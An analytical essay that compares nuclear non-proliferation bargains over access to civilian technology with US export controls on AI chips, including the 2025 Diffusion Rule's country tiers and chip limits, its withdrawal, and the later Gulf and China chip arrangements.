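Other motives could have produced the same behaviour. A government may forgo nuclear weapons because its neighbours would respond by building them too, because an ally has promised to defend it, because a superpower has pressured it, or because it never wanted them. Any of these governments might still welcome a reactor and tell the United Nations that the reactor was why it gave up the weapons option.

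### What countries wanted and what they got

Developing countries almost certainly wanted nuclear technology. When Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia in April 1955, their final communiqué stressed the importance of peaceful nuclear energy and called for the speedy creation of the IAEA. Futter and Samuel point out in *Accommodating Nutopia* (2023) that it did not mention non-proliferation. Some governments have also taken practical steps to obtain the technology. Futter and Samuel name 25 developing countries that stepped up their pursuit of nuclear energy from the early 2010s, and about a third of them completed IAEA reviews of their readiness.

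Governments have defended other countries' access too. Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela were among those that complained of political manipulation when the IAEA's Board restricted technical co-operation with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. None of the five was losing a project of its own, so they were presumably worried about the precedent.

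The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, to $156 million in 2024, according to Goodman. Most of that 62-fold rise reflects higher prices, a larger world population and more IAEA members. Goodman puts the increase at about 50% more than those three factors explain. Spread over 56 years, the extra growth is slow:

1.5^(1/56) − 1 ≈ 0.7% a year

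The sum is also small compared with the cost of nuclear plants. A year's assistance for the whole world would pay for less than a tenth of the enrichment plant that Areva planned in Idaho. The money achieves much more in medicine and farming, where it helps countries set up radiotherapy or control insect pests. Nuclear power spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30 today, mostly through contracts between companies and agreements between governments rather than through this assistance.

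Countries did not have to join the treaty to get the IAEA's help. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists assistance the IAEA gave between 1997 and 2007 to countries outside the treaty. Joining did improve a country's chances of getting extra money from donors.

Developing countries say that export controls reduce what they receive. Giovanna Maletta, Mark Bromley and Kolja Brockmann examined the role and impact of these controls in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, which the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium published in April 2025. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, cites their paper when he discusses the complaint, and sees little empirical evidence that the controls infringe anyone's rights. The growth he describes doesn't show what countries would have bought from more willing suppliers,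 but it does make it hard to argue that the controls have shut developing countries out of nuclear technology in general. A government that wanted centrifuges could still object to the controls, even if it accepted all of Goodman's figures.

### Joining for the technology, or for fear of losing it

Most members gave up little when they renounced nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts only 17 countries that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. He lists 28 others that built, began or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons, though four of them explored the idea. A country with no interest in weapons might join for little or no benefit, so its decision to join is weak evidence of how much it valued access.

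Countries that hesitated to join non-proliferation agreements are more informative cases. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, studied how governments decided whether to join. After India's test in 1974, most major suppliers made nuclear assistance conditional on joining, and she concludes that this was an effective way to persuade states to join, above all the NPT. Her evidence is case studies, which can show what influenced a government's decision but not how many governments were influenced in the same way.

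Japan's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of offering nuclear supplies from the effect of threatening to withhold them. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, at first secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. India's nuclear test changed his mind, and the United States and Canada then implied that Japan's nuclear supplies would be at risk if it did not ratify.

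Scholars disagree about whether to call this coercion. Gibbons's later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, traces American efforts to win support for the treaty and related agreements in Indonesia, Japan, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba. She argues that countries with close ties to the American-led order needed only modest diplomatic effort, that others needed material inducements or a personal appeal from the White House, and that the United States rarely used coercion. Miller, one of the book's reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), objects that much of what Gibbons describes looks like coercion, including the warning to Japan, threats to Egypt and South Africa, and pressure on Indonesia.

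A supplier that reserves its fuel for treaty members is also threatening to withhold it from everyone else. Under Hurd's test, the same condition can be coercion for one country and an inducement for another, depending on what each already had. Japan had built power stations that relied on imported uranium, so a cut-off would have left it worse off than before. Indonesia had no power reactors, so the promise of technology was closer to an inducement.

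The Japanese case also helps to separate the effect of access from that of alliance. The United States had promised to defend Japan, so Japan could have taken an American warning about fuel as a warning about the alliance too. Canada had made no such promise, and its leverage came from uranium. But Japan faced both governments at once, and nobody can say which it would have defied if it had faced only one.

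There is much less evidence that access keeps countries in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal a few months after an American-led consortium had begun building a power reactor there. The 1994 agreement behind the project was already collapsing, so the case is weak evidence of what a reliable offer could do. Still, the construction did not stop a government that wanted a bomb from leaving. Access does seem to have persuaded some hesitant countries to join, though partly because suppliers threatened to take it away.

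### Whether civilian aid restrains or tempts

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear co-operation signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This suggests that access undermines the restraint it is supposed to secure. The finding held even for seemingly innocuous aid, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. In a Council on Foreign Relations post, Fuhrmann gives the example of Iran, which between 1988 and 1992 secretly ran reprocessing experiments on fuel pellets irradiated in its foreign-supplied research reactor in Tehran.

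Two other studies reached similar conclusions about particular kinds of help. Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* that sensitive transfers, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, are an important determinant of proliferation. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical co-operation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear aid. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries that received help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Fuel-cycle help is the part of the programme closest to weapons, and the finding gives no reason to suspect medical aid such as radiotherapy.

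Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. He compared every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, and counted a country as starting to seek weapons when its government took an important step towards a bomb, such as a cabinet-level decision. The numbers of starts below are derived from the rates he reports.

| What counts as a nuclear power programme | Starts in countries without one | Starts in countries with one |
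|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 14 in 5,606 country-years (0.25%) | 1 in 592 (0.17%) |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 11 in 5,418 country-years (0.20%) | 4 in 780 (0.51%) |

Countries with power reactors in operation or under construction started weapons programmes two and a half times as often as countries without them. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. It rests on four cases, and is no longer even marginally statistically significant if Iran is left out. Iran's power project was dormant when it began to seek weapons.

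Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and also better able to build bombs. After Miller adjusts for this, nuclear power is associated with 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that is far from statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. He ran nine such regressions with different measures and adjustments. The estimated effect of nuclear power was negative in seven and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine. These results count against a strong link between nuclear power and weapons, but with only 15 programme starts in the data, they could easily miss a weak one, as Miller acknowledges.

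He found a similar pattern among countries that were already seeking a bomb. Four of the nine with nuclear power programmes acquired one (44%), compared with three of the eight without (38%). Counting North Korea as having a programme, because of its unfinished reactor, changes the rates to 50% and 29%. The comparison depends too much on how one country is classified to settle whether power programmes made acquiring a bomb more likely.

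Fuhrmann and Miller disagree mainly because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, and more than 20 countries in his data signed one on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued weapons at some point. If such a country signed its agreement before it pursued weapons, it supports Fuhrmann's link between aid and weapons, but Miller counts it as having sought a bomb without a nuclear power programme. Both findings can therefore be right. Training, research reactors and contacts may help a country start a weapons effort, while a working power industry may hold one back.

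Hymans (2011) goes further and argues from the case of Yugoslavia that civilian co-operation can often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. One case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reminder that a country can receive aid without learning to use it.

Fuhrmann's result also conflicts less with Gibbons's than it seems to. Gibbons asks whether aid persuaded governments to join agreements, while Fuhrmann asks whether it preceded weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's data begin in 1950 and include the years when Canada could give India a reactor without inspections, but Gibbons's argument is mainly about the period after 1974, when suppliers attached conditions. Whether aid was useful or dangerous may have depended on whether recipients had to make commitments in return.

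Suppliers also chose their customers for political reasons. In a companion article, Fuhrmann found that they gave civilian aid to strengthen their alliances, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Many recipients therefore had good relations with a powerful supplier, and those that accepted the controls may have done so more to keep those relations than to get a reactor. A government already considering a bomb also has its own reasons to seek civilian agreements, which would produce part of Fuhrmann's correlation even if the aid did not change any government's intentions.

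Miller explains his result by arguing that nuclear power exposes a country to outsiders. The country has to buy regularly from foreign companies, so intelligence agencies can watch its purchases, and inspectors usually monitor its reactors. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all did secret weapons work without a power industry. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq and thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on buying a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

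American officials saw the advantage of other countries' dependence early on. A 1957 National Security Council report predicted that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". A government study of May 1974 listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign programmes. On this view, access works because a country that relies on imported fuel would risk losing it by breaking the rules. Dependence can lead countries to accept the controls while it lasts, but it cannot make the controls legitimate.

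### Accepting the treaty and contesting the controls

It is hard to tell whether treaty members accept the suppliers' controls, because export controls bind the exporter and do not require the buyer's consent. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a buyer a centrifuge, the buyer can protest, look elsewhere or build its own. A buyer that does none of these may accept the controls, or it may have had no use for the centrifuge.

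Stricter inspection is a better test, since a government has to agree to it. Futter and Samuel reported in 2023 that the Additional Protocol, which provides for such inspection, was in force in 138 states, but that Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela had not begun to negotiate one. They say these countries refuse on principle until the nuclear powers and industrial countries honour their promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. Principle may not be the only reason, since Miller lists Syria among the countries that secretly pursued weapons. Refusing is also easier for a country that already has most of the technology it needs, as Argentina and Brazil do.

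The Non-Aligned states were already objecting to conditions on technology transfers in 1979, and Indonesia was still raising their objections at the United Nations in October 2016. Goodman says most countries nonetheless recognise that the suppliers' guidelines support the treaty's aims. A government can hold both views, wanting other countries' nuclear trade controlled while objecting to who writes the rules.

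Scholars also disagree about how much fairness matters. In her book, Gibbons concludes that American diplomacy, not fairness, explains why Indonesia, Egypt and South Africa went along with the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Tannenwald gives fairness a much larger role. But Gibbons is explaining why governments signed or gave way on a particular occasion, while Tannenwald also asks whether they regard the arrangement as just and will do more for it. Tannenwald's example of Non-Aligned states declining stronger inspections fits the later refusals of the Additional Protocol. Unfair terms seem not to have kept many countries out of the treaty, but they have made it harder to get members to do more.

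Most members, then, have accepted the controls in the sense that they comply and remain members. Many still contest them, and access has not persuaded those governments that the controls are legitimate.

### What countries would have done without access

No study can observe how the same governments would have acted without the offer of access. Scholars can at best ask whether other causes would have been enough to make those governments accept the controls.

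Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), model the regime as a bargain among powerful states. If they are right, restraint depends mainly on whether those states keep cooperating, and benefits for everyone else at most make enforcement easier. A model can show that such a bargain could hold, but not that states actually made it, and the negotiations of the 1960s fit this one only partly. The American and Soviet delegates worked together, but they also adjusted Article IV to win votes, which they probably would not have done if they had expected weaker states to sign anyway.

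The number of countries seeking a bomb has fallen steeply since the treaty's early years. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that the distribution of power among states affects how easily a country seeking a bomb can get foreign help. An H-Diplo reviewer of her work thinks the growing strength of the treaty and the suppliers' groups explains the trend more easily. Neither explanation treats the benefits of access as the main cause.

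Losing access to nuclear trade did not persuade the countries that most wanted weapons to join the treaty. After the suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale in 1992, India, Pakistan and Israel could have regained normal trade by disarming and joining, but none of them did. Security mattered more to them than reactors, as it had to India and Australia in 1968.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closer to a test for everyone else. Under it, countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons would do so again, on stronger terms, without being offered new technology. Futter and Samuel argue that the treaty would have failed if it had not protected peaceful nuclear energy.

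They argue that the treaty needed Non-Aligned and other developing countries, many of which hoped to use nuclear energy, to reach the 50 ratifications required for it to enter into force. Its supporters also included neutral countries that feared a nuclear war nearby, such as Austria and Ireland, and countries that had suffered from nuclear tests, such as Kazakhstan and several Pacific island states, but these two groups were too small to reach 50 on their own.

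The treaty's first draft had no clause on peaceful use. Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and the Philippines each asked for one, and the final preamble states that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Anti-nuclear campaigners disliked the result. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War had urged the negotiators not to encourage nuclear power in any way. At the first meeting of the treaty's members, in Vienna in June 2022, Nepal, the Philippines and Vietnam were among the countries that repeated their claim to peaceful use.

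Futter and Samuel infer from such statements that many of these countries would otherwise have refused to sign. The statements do not quite prove this. No government opposed the clause, so its supporters never had to choose between the clause and the treaty, and some may have asked for it simply because they could get it without giving anything up. The clause also gave them nothing new, since the first draft had left their rights under the NPT untouched.

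The negotiators disagreed about inspections. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the treaty to require the Additional Protocol. Several states refused, and South Africa's ambassador argued that the treaty should impose no obligations beyond those of the NPT. The final text requires no more intrusive safeguards than its members had already accepted. Developing countries thus agreed to a second ban on nuclear weapons without receiving technology in return, but some would not agree to tighter checks on their civilian programmes.

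This suggests that most of these countries would have renounced the bomb without much inducement, because they did not want it or felt safer if nobody had it. They were far less willing to lose civilian technology as a result. Access probably mattered to them less as a reward for accepting controls than as a limit on how far the controls could go. The claim that they accepted the controls only because of access remains unproved. It is most plausible for a few countries, such as Japan, that hesitated over the treaty while their power stations depended on imported fuel.

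## Country tiers for AI chips in the US rule of January 2025

Developers train and run advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), because ordinary processors are too slow for the calculations. The United States can restrict these chips because American companies design most of the best ones and US export law also covers chips made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants built with either.

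On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration used this power to set terms for every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that licenses exports, issued them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January as 90 FR 4544. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes the bureau's earlier chip controls as a simple line around China and a few other countries.

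The bureau never enforced the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. But the rule had specified much that Article IV of the NPT leaves open, including how much each country could buy and how it could get more.

### Three tiers

The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips "to or within any destination worldwide", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). It divided countries into three groups through exceptions and different standards for reviewing licence applications.

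| Tier | Members | Terms for the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence needed, once the buyer has signed a certificate |
| Middle | All countries in neither of the other tiers | Licences presumed approved up to a national limit, then refused |
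| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licences presumed denied |

*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the rule, stated that no restrictions applied to sales to the 18 partners in the top tier. This was nearly true, but their companies had to certify that, without the bureau's permission, they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The exemption also depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so a Polish company could not use it to buy chips for a data centre in Berlin.

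The rule took its bottom tier from a list of countries under arms embargoes, which the law firm Perkins Coie gives in full in its summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Haiti and the Central African Republic therefore faced the same terms as China, although neither was a plausible rival in AI.

The middle tier included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Switzerland and Israel. The rule also split the European Union, with ten member states in the top tier and 17 outside it, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

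### What the limits came to in chips

The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This gives:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

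National limit = 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

Small-order limit = 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips a year

The White House gave the same limits in round numbers, as 50,000 and 1,700 advanced GPUs.

The national limit, called a country allocation in the rule, was a single total for 2025 to 2027 shared by all of a country's licensed buyers. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward it. Newer chips would have used up the limit faster because each has a higher TPP. About 22,000 Nvidia B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, would have reached it.

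Every middle-tier country had the same allocation, whatever its population. Malta, with about 560,000 people, could have bought one H100 for every 11 inhabitants, while India, with about 1.45 billion, could have bought one for every 29,000.

The small-order exception set a yearly limit for each buyer, counted at the level of the ultimate parent company, although the White House described it as a limit on each order. Within the yearly limit, a university or hospital needed no licence, and its chips did not count against the country's allocation.

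#### Approved operators

Companies planning larger data centres could apply to become "validated end users", of which there were two kinds.

A national operator could be headquartered anywhere outside the bottom tier, but needed separate approval for each country where it built data centers. Each operator's limit in each country rose in steps from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (320,000 H100s). Chips bought under this limit did not count against the country's allocation.

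A universal operator had to be headquartered in the top tier, and a single approval let it build anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. If an operator reached the 7% limit in three middle-tier countries, it would have only 4% left for all the others. Middle-tier governments would have been competing for the same few cloud companies.

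Both kinds of operator had to meet strict security standards, with yearly outside audits, vetted staff and no windows in the core server areas. They had to stop depending on advanced chips from China, report their stock of chips to the bureau twice a year, and ensure that nobody used the chips for human rights abuses. They needed permission to train the most advanced closed models, which developers keep private, in a middle-tier country. They could run such models there without permission, and adapt them using up to a quarter of the computation used in the original training.

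#### More chips in return for assurances

A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1,580 million TPP (nearly 100,000 H100s), by giving the United States assurances. According to the White House, these would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The regulations did not specify what a government had to promise and listed no government that had qualified.

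### A national data centre for Maravia

Suppose Maravia, the invented country with one reactor and no enrichment plant, is in the middle tier. Its government wants a national data centre with 60,000 H100s, which total 949 million TPP. A Maravian bank and a phone company already hold licences for 8,000 more.

The small-order exception is of little use because, at 1,700 chips a year, the project would take 35 years. Ordinary licences would provide the 41,900 chips left in the allocation, 18,100 fewer than the government needs. Until the end of 2027, other Maravian companies could then only place small orders or go through an approved operator.

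The government could offer assurances in return for a larger allocation, which would have to rise by at least 36% to cover 68,000 chips. The rule permitted an increase of up to 100% but did not guarantee any increase, so the outcome would depend on the negotiations.

Maravia's state telecoms company could instead have applied to become a national operator. The company's limit would have been just high enough for 60,000 chips by the second quarter of 2025, without using any of the national allocation. Maravia would probably have had to negotiate with Washington on this route too, because although one passage of the rule provides that American officials "may" first seek assurances from the operator's government, another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of approval. The company would also have had to give the bureau a list of its customers and let American officials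 review its records on site.

The last possibility is to invite an American cloud company with universal approval. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could place the equivalent of 70,000 in Maravia. The government would avoid most of the paperwork, but the company would own the chips, and Maravia would rent its national data centre as a service.

### Why the administration wanted limits

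In its introduction to the rule, the bureau argued that more capable AI models would help hostile governments and groups with military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It was also concerned that such models would make it easier for people without expert training to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on data about chemical compounds might supply instructions and help correct mistakes. The bureau also expected AI to improve access to health care, education and food, and presented the exceptions as a way to spread those benefits to users it could trust.

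The White House also gave economic reasons. It did not want to "offshore" the technology, and it wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It said universal operators would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, another law firm's analysis, also describes keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries as an aim of the rule.

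The rule's economic aims made it harder to defend abroad than nuclear controls. Most governments agree that fewer countries should have nuclear weapons, even when they resent the suppliers' methods. A government in the middle tier might share the worry about AI-assisted weapons, but it had no reason to want American companies to stay ahead of its own. Nuclear suppliers have usually had to answer the charge that their controls protect their industries, whereas the White House listed an advantage for American industry among the rule's purposes.

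### Comparison with the nuclear offers

Nuclear suppliers can sell reactor fuel without selling enrichment plants. It is harder to separate uses of AI chips, because the same chips can train a model or run one. The rule therefore limited the quantity of chips exported and set conditions on their use. People in middle-tier countries could use advanced models over the internet, but the bureau would by default deny licences to transfer the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models to companies headquartered outside the top tier. These were the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

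The controls also covered what buyers made with the chips. A Maravian company that trained a comparable closed model at home on the controlled chips would have needed an American licence to export the weights. Uranium suppliers claim a similar right when they set conditions that bind every later owner of their material.

| Question | NPT Article IV | IAEA fuel bank | Diffusion Rule, middle tier |
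|---|---|---|---|
| What does the supplier promise? | To facilitate "the fullest possible exchange", with no quantity | 90 tonnes of LEU in store, sold at replacement cost | To presume approval of licences up to 790 million TPP |
| What does the recipient give up? | Nuclear weapons, and freedom from inspection | Freedom to enrich, reprocess or pass on the fuel without consent | Nothing for the basic allocation; assurances or audited security for more |
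| Are the conditions known and equal? | The right is equal; suppliers decide each sale | Five criteria, the same for every member | Limits known and equal within the tier; no test for entering the top tier |
| Who can interrupt supply? | Each supplier | The IAEA, by finding a country ineligible | The US government |
| Do recipients help make the rules? | They negotiated the text and chose whether to join | They voted on the IAEA's Board | They could send comments |

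The rule was a better offer than Article IV in one respect. A planning ministry could work out from the regulations how many chips its country could license by 2027 and which kinds of approval would allow more, whereas no developing country has ever been able to calculate its share of the "fullest possible exchange" that Article IV promises.

The basic allocation was closer to a ration than to an access bargain, because a government did not have to commit to anything to receive it. Countries had to bargain only if they wanted more, and the offer was then partly relief from a limit that the same rule had imposed. Poland had been free to import any number of these chips without a licence, so even the doubled allocation would have left it worse off. The United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, and would at least have gained a published figure and the exception for small orders. By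 Hurd's test, which compares an actor's position before and after, the rule was more coercive towards Poland, a NATO ally, than towards the United Arab Emirates.

The top tier was the least predictable part of the rule. The White House described its members as places with robust technology protection and technology sectors that fitted American security and foreign policy interests. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes them as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. Neither description gives specific criteria that a country could work to meet, and Portugal could not tell from the rule why it was in a lower tier than Spain. By contrast, a country that fails one of the fuel bank's five criteria knows what it has to fix.

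#### A single supplier and no duty to sell

The rule did not oblige anyone to supply chips to any recipient. A buyer with a licence still had to persuade Nvidia or another company to sell at the market price. Licences would generally have lasted one year, and officials could revise the allocations annually. A national operator could lose its approval if either government ended the arrangement on which the approval depended.

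Cutting off a country's chip supply would have done less immediate harm than a nuclear fuel embargo, because installed chips keep working, while a reactor stops when its fuel runs out. The country would have suffered later, as its chips wore out and other countries bought faster ones. A customer renting chips from an American cloud company would have had less protection, since the company could end the service without moving any hardware.

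The White House reported ten months of discussions with foreign allies and partners, industry and members of Congress before the rule came out. Once it was published, foreign governments could comment on the same terms as anyone else. The Federal Register entry for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 comments, all on a text that had already taken effect. Developing countries had far more influence on the plan for the fuel bank.

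### Objections

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk", and that it should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of harm to the three countries' AI industries. Members of the European Parliament raised the same concern about the single market in a debate on 11 February. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

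These statements called for the United States to treat all EU members as it treated Germany and France. They did not dispute that it could restrict chips or rank countries. South Korea made a similar complaint when Washington let Japan reprocess nuclear fuel. A government that objects only to its own place in a ranking may accept the ranking once it moves up, so the European protests are weak evidence that the rule's critics thought chip controls illegitimate.

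The evidence on middle-tier governments outside the EU is less direct. When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It had a motive to exaggerate this damage, because the rule was its predecessor's policy. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes protests from American partners and allies as part of the background to the withdrawal.

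Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the US-based Semiconductor Industry Association also protested, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*.

Analysts disagreed about whether the rule would work. The Diplomat's article argued that it implied a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, and that it might well have the opposite of its intended effect. Nuclear history offers some support for that prediction, since Brazil turned to West Germany within a year of learning that its American enrichment contracts were no longer firm. The officials who drafted the rule evidently saw the danger, because they required approved operators to stop relying on Chinese chips. That condition would have bound companies that wanted American approval, but not a government that had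 given up on it.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, supported the rule's main security aims. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), its comments to the bureau, concluded that the rule, despite its risks, could help preserve American leadership and limit technology transfers to adversaries. Neither view was tested, because no country ever reached its limit or was refused a licence under the rule.

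### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission of the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffery Kessler, the bureau's under secretary, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The bureau promised a replacement, and in the meantime the administration turned to separate deals and licences.

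The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May 2026, found that the rule was still in effect because the bureau had not taken the formal steps to repeal it. It also found that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the bureau should have submitted to Congress.

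The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), ending the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the provision that applies US export law to advanced chips made abroad, wherever they are going.

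## Chip access by negotiation and licence, May 2025 to December 2026

Trump landed in Riyadh with the heads of several American technology companies on the day his administration announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. Without the rule's country limits, companies in most of the world could keep buying AI chips without an American licence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which still needed licences under the 2023 rules, became the first countries to negotiate their own terms. Both wanted far more chips than the Diffusion Rule's basic allocation would have given them.

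### The Gulf agreements

On 15 May, Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Diffusion Rule's basic allocation would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years.

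In return, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. They also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones to stop chips being diverted to other countries. During the same trip, Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and it later raised the figure to almost $1 trillion.

The licences came slowly, and press reports attributed part of the delay to American officials who wanted to see firm Emirati investments first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Suppose each GB300 counted for no more than the older B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP:

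35,000 × 36,000 = 1,260 million TPP

Each company could thus buy about 60% more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allocation for its whole country. But the authorisation covered only about a third of G42's reported share for one year.

In these access bargains, the United States asked the Gulf states for capital as well as promises about how they would use the chips. Nuclear suppliers mostly asked for promises about use. The nearest nuclear precedent is Iran's loan to, and shareholding in, the Eurodif enrichment plant, which secured no fuel for Iran after its relations with France broke down. The Emirates are better placed in one respect, because chips installed in Abu Dhabi keep working whatever happens to Emirati money in the United States.

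Jordan and Egypt also needed licences under the older rules, and neither could offer anything comparable to the Gulf states' investments. Their companies could still apply for chips one order at a time, which may have been enough for a university or a bank. But the Gulf agreements did not give them a published investment figure or security standard to aim for. A government without a sovereign wealth fund could promise strict security, but it could not know how much security would make up for the lack of investment.

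### Complete systems for export

A second route depended less on the buyer's wealth. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export complete American AI systems, or "full-stack" packages. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming, and name the countries they hoped to sell to. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and federal agencies could support the winners with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

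The financing could matter a great deal to poorer countries, and Article IV of the NPT offered no such financing. But companies, not governments, had to apply to the programme, so a country that no American seller was interested in would get no package. Sellers still had to obtain any export licence the chips required.

A buyer of a complete system would depend on American companies for more than the hardware. Russia similarly sells reactors with fuel for the reactor's lifetime, which suits a country that wants electricity but not one that wants its own fuel industry. A health ministry might be content with a working American system, while a government that hoped to train its own models would want only the chips.

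### Easier terms for China

China, the main target of the chip controls, also got better terms. In December 2025 Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau would now judge sales of chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

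Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists what an exporter had to certify. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the computing power sold to China and Macau had to stay below half of what American customers had received. The sale could not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed for similar or better chips. The exporter also had to describe the buyer's security and identify any remote users in eight countries, including Russia and Iran.

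On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they were imported into the United States for customers elsewhere. The rule required testing in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan for China would have to enter the country and incur the tariff. Mayer Brown connects this with Trump's earlier statement that a quarter of the proceeds would go to the United States.

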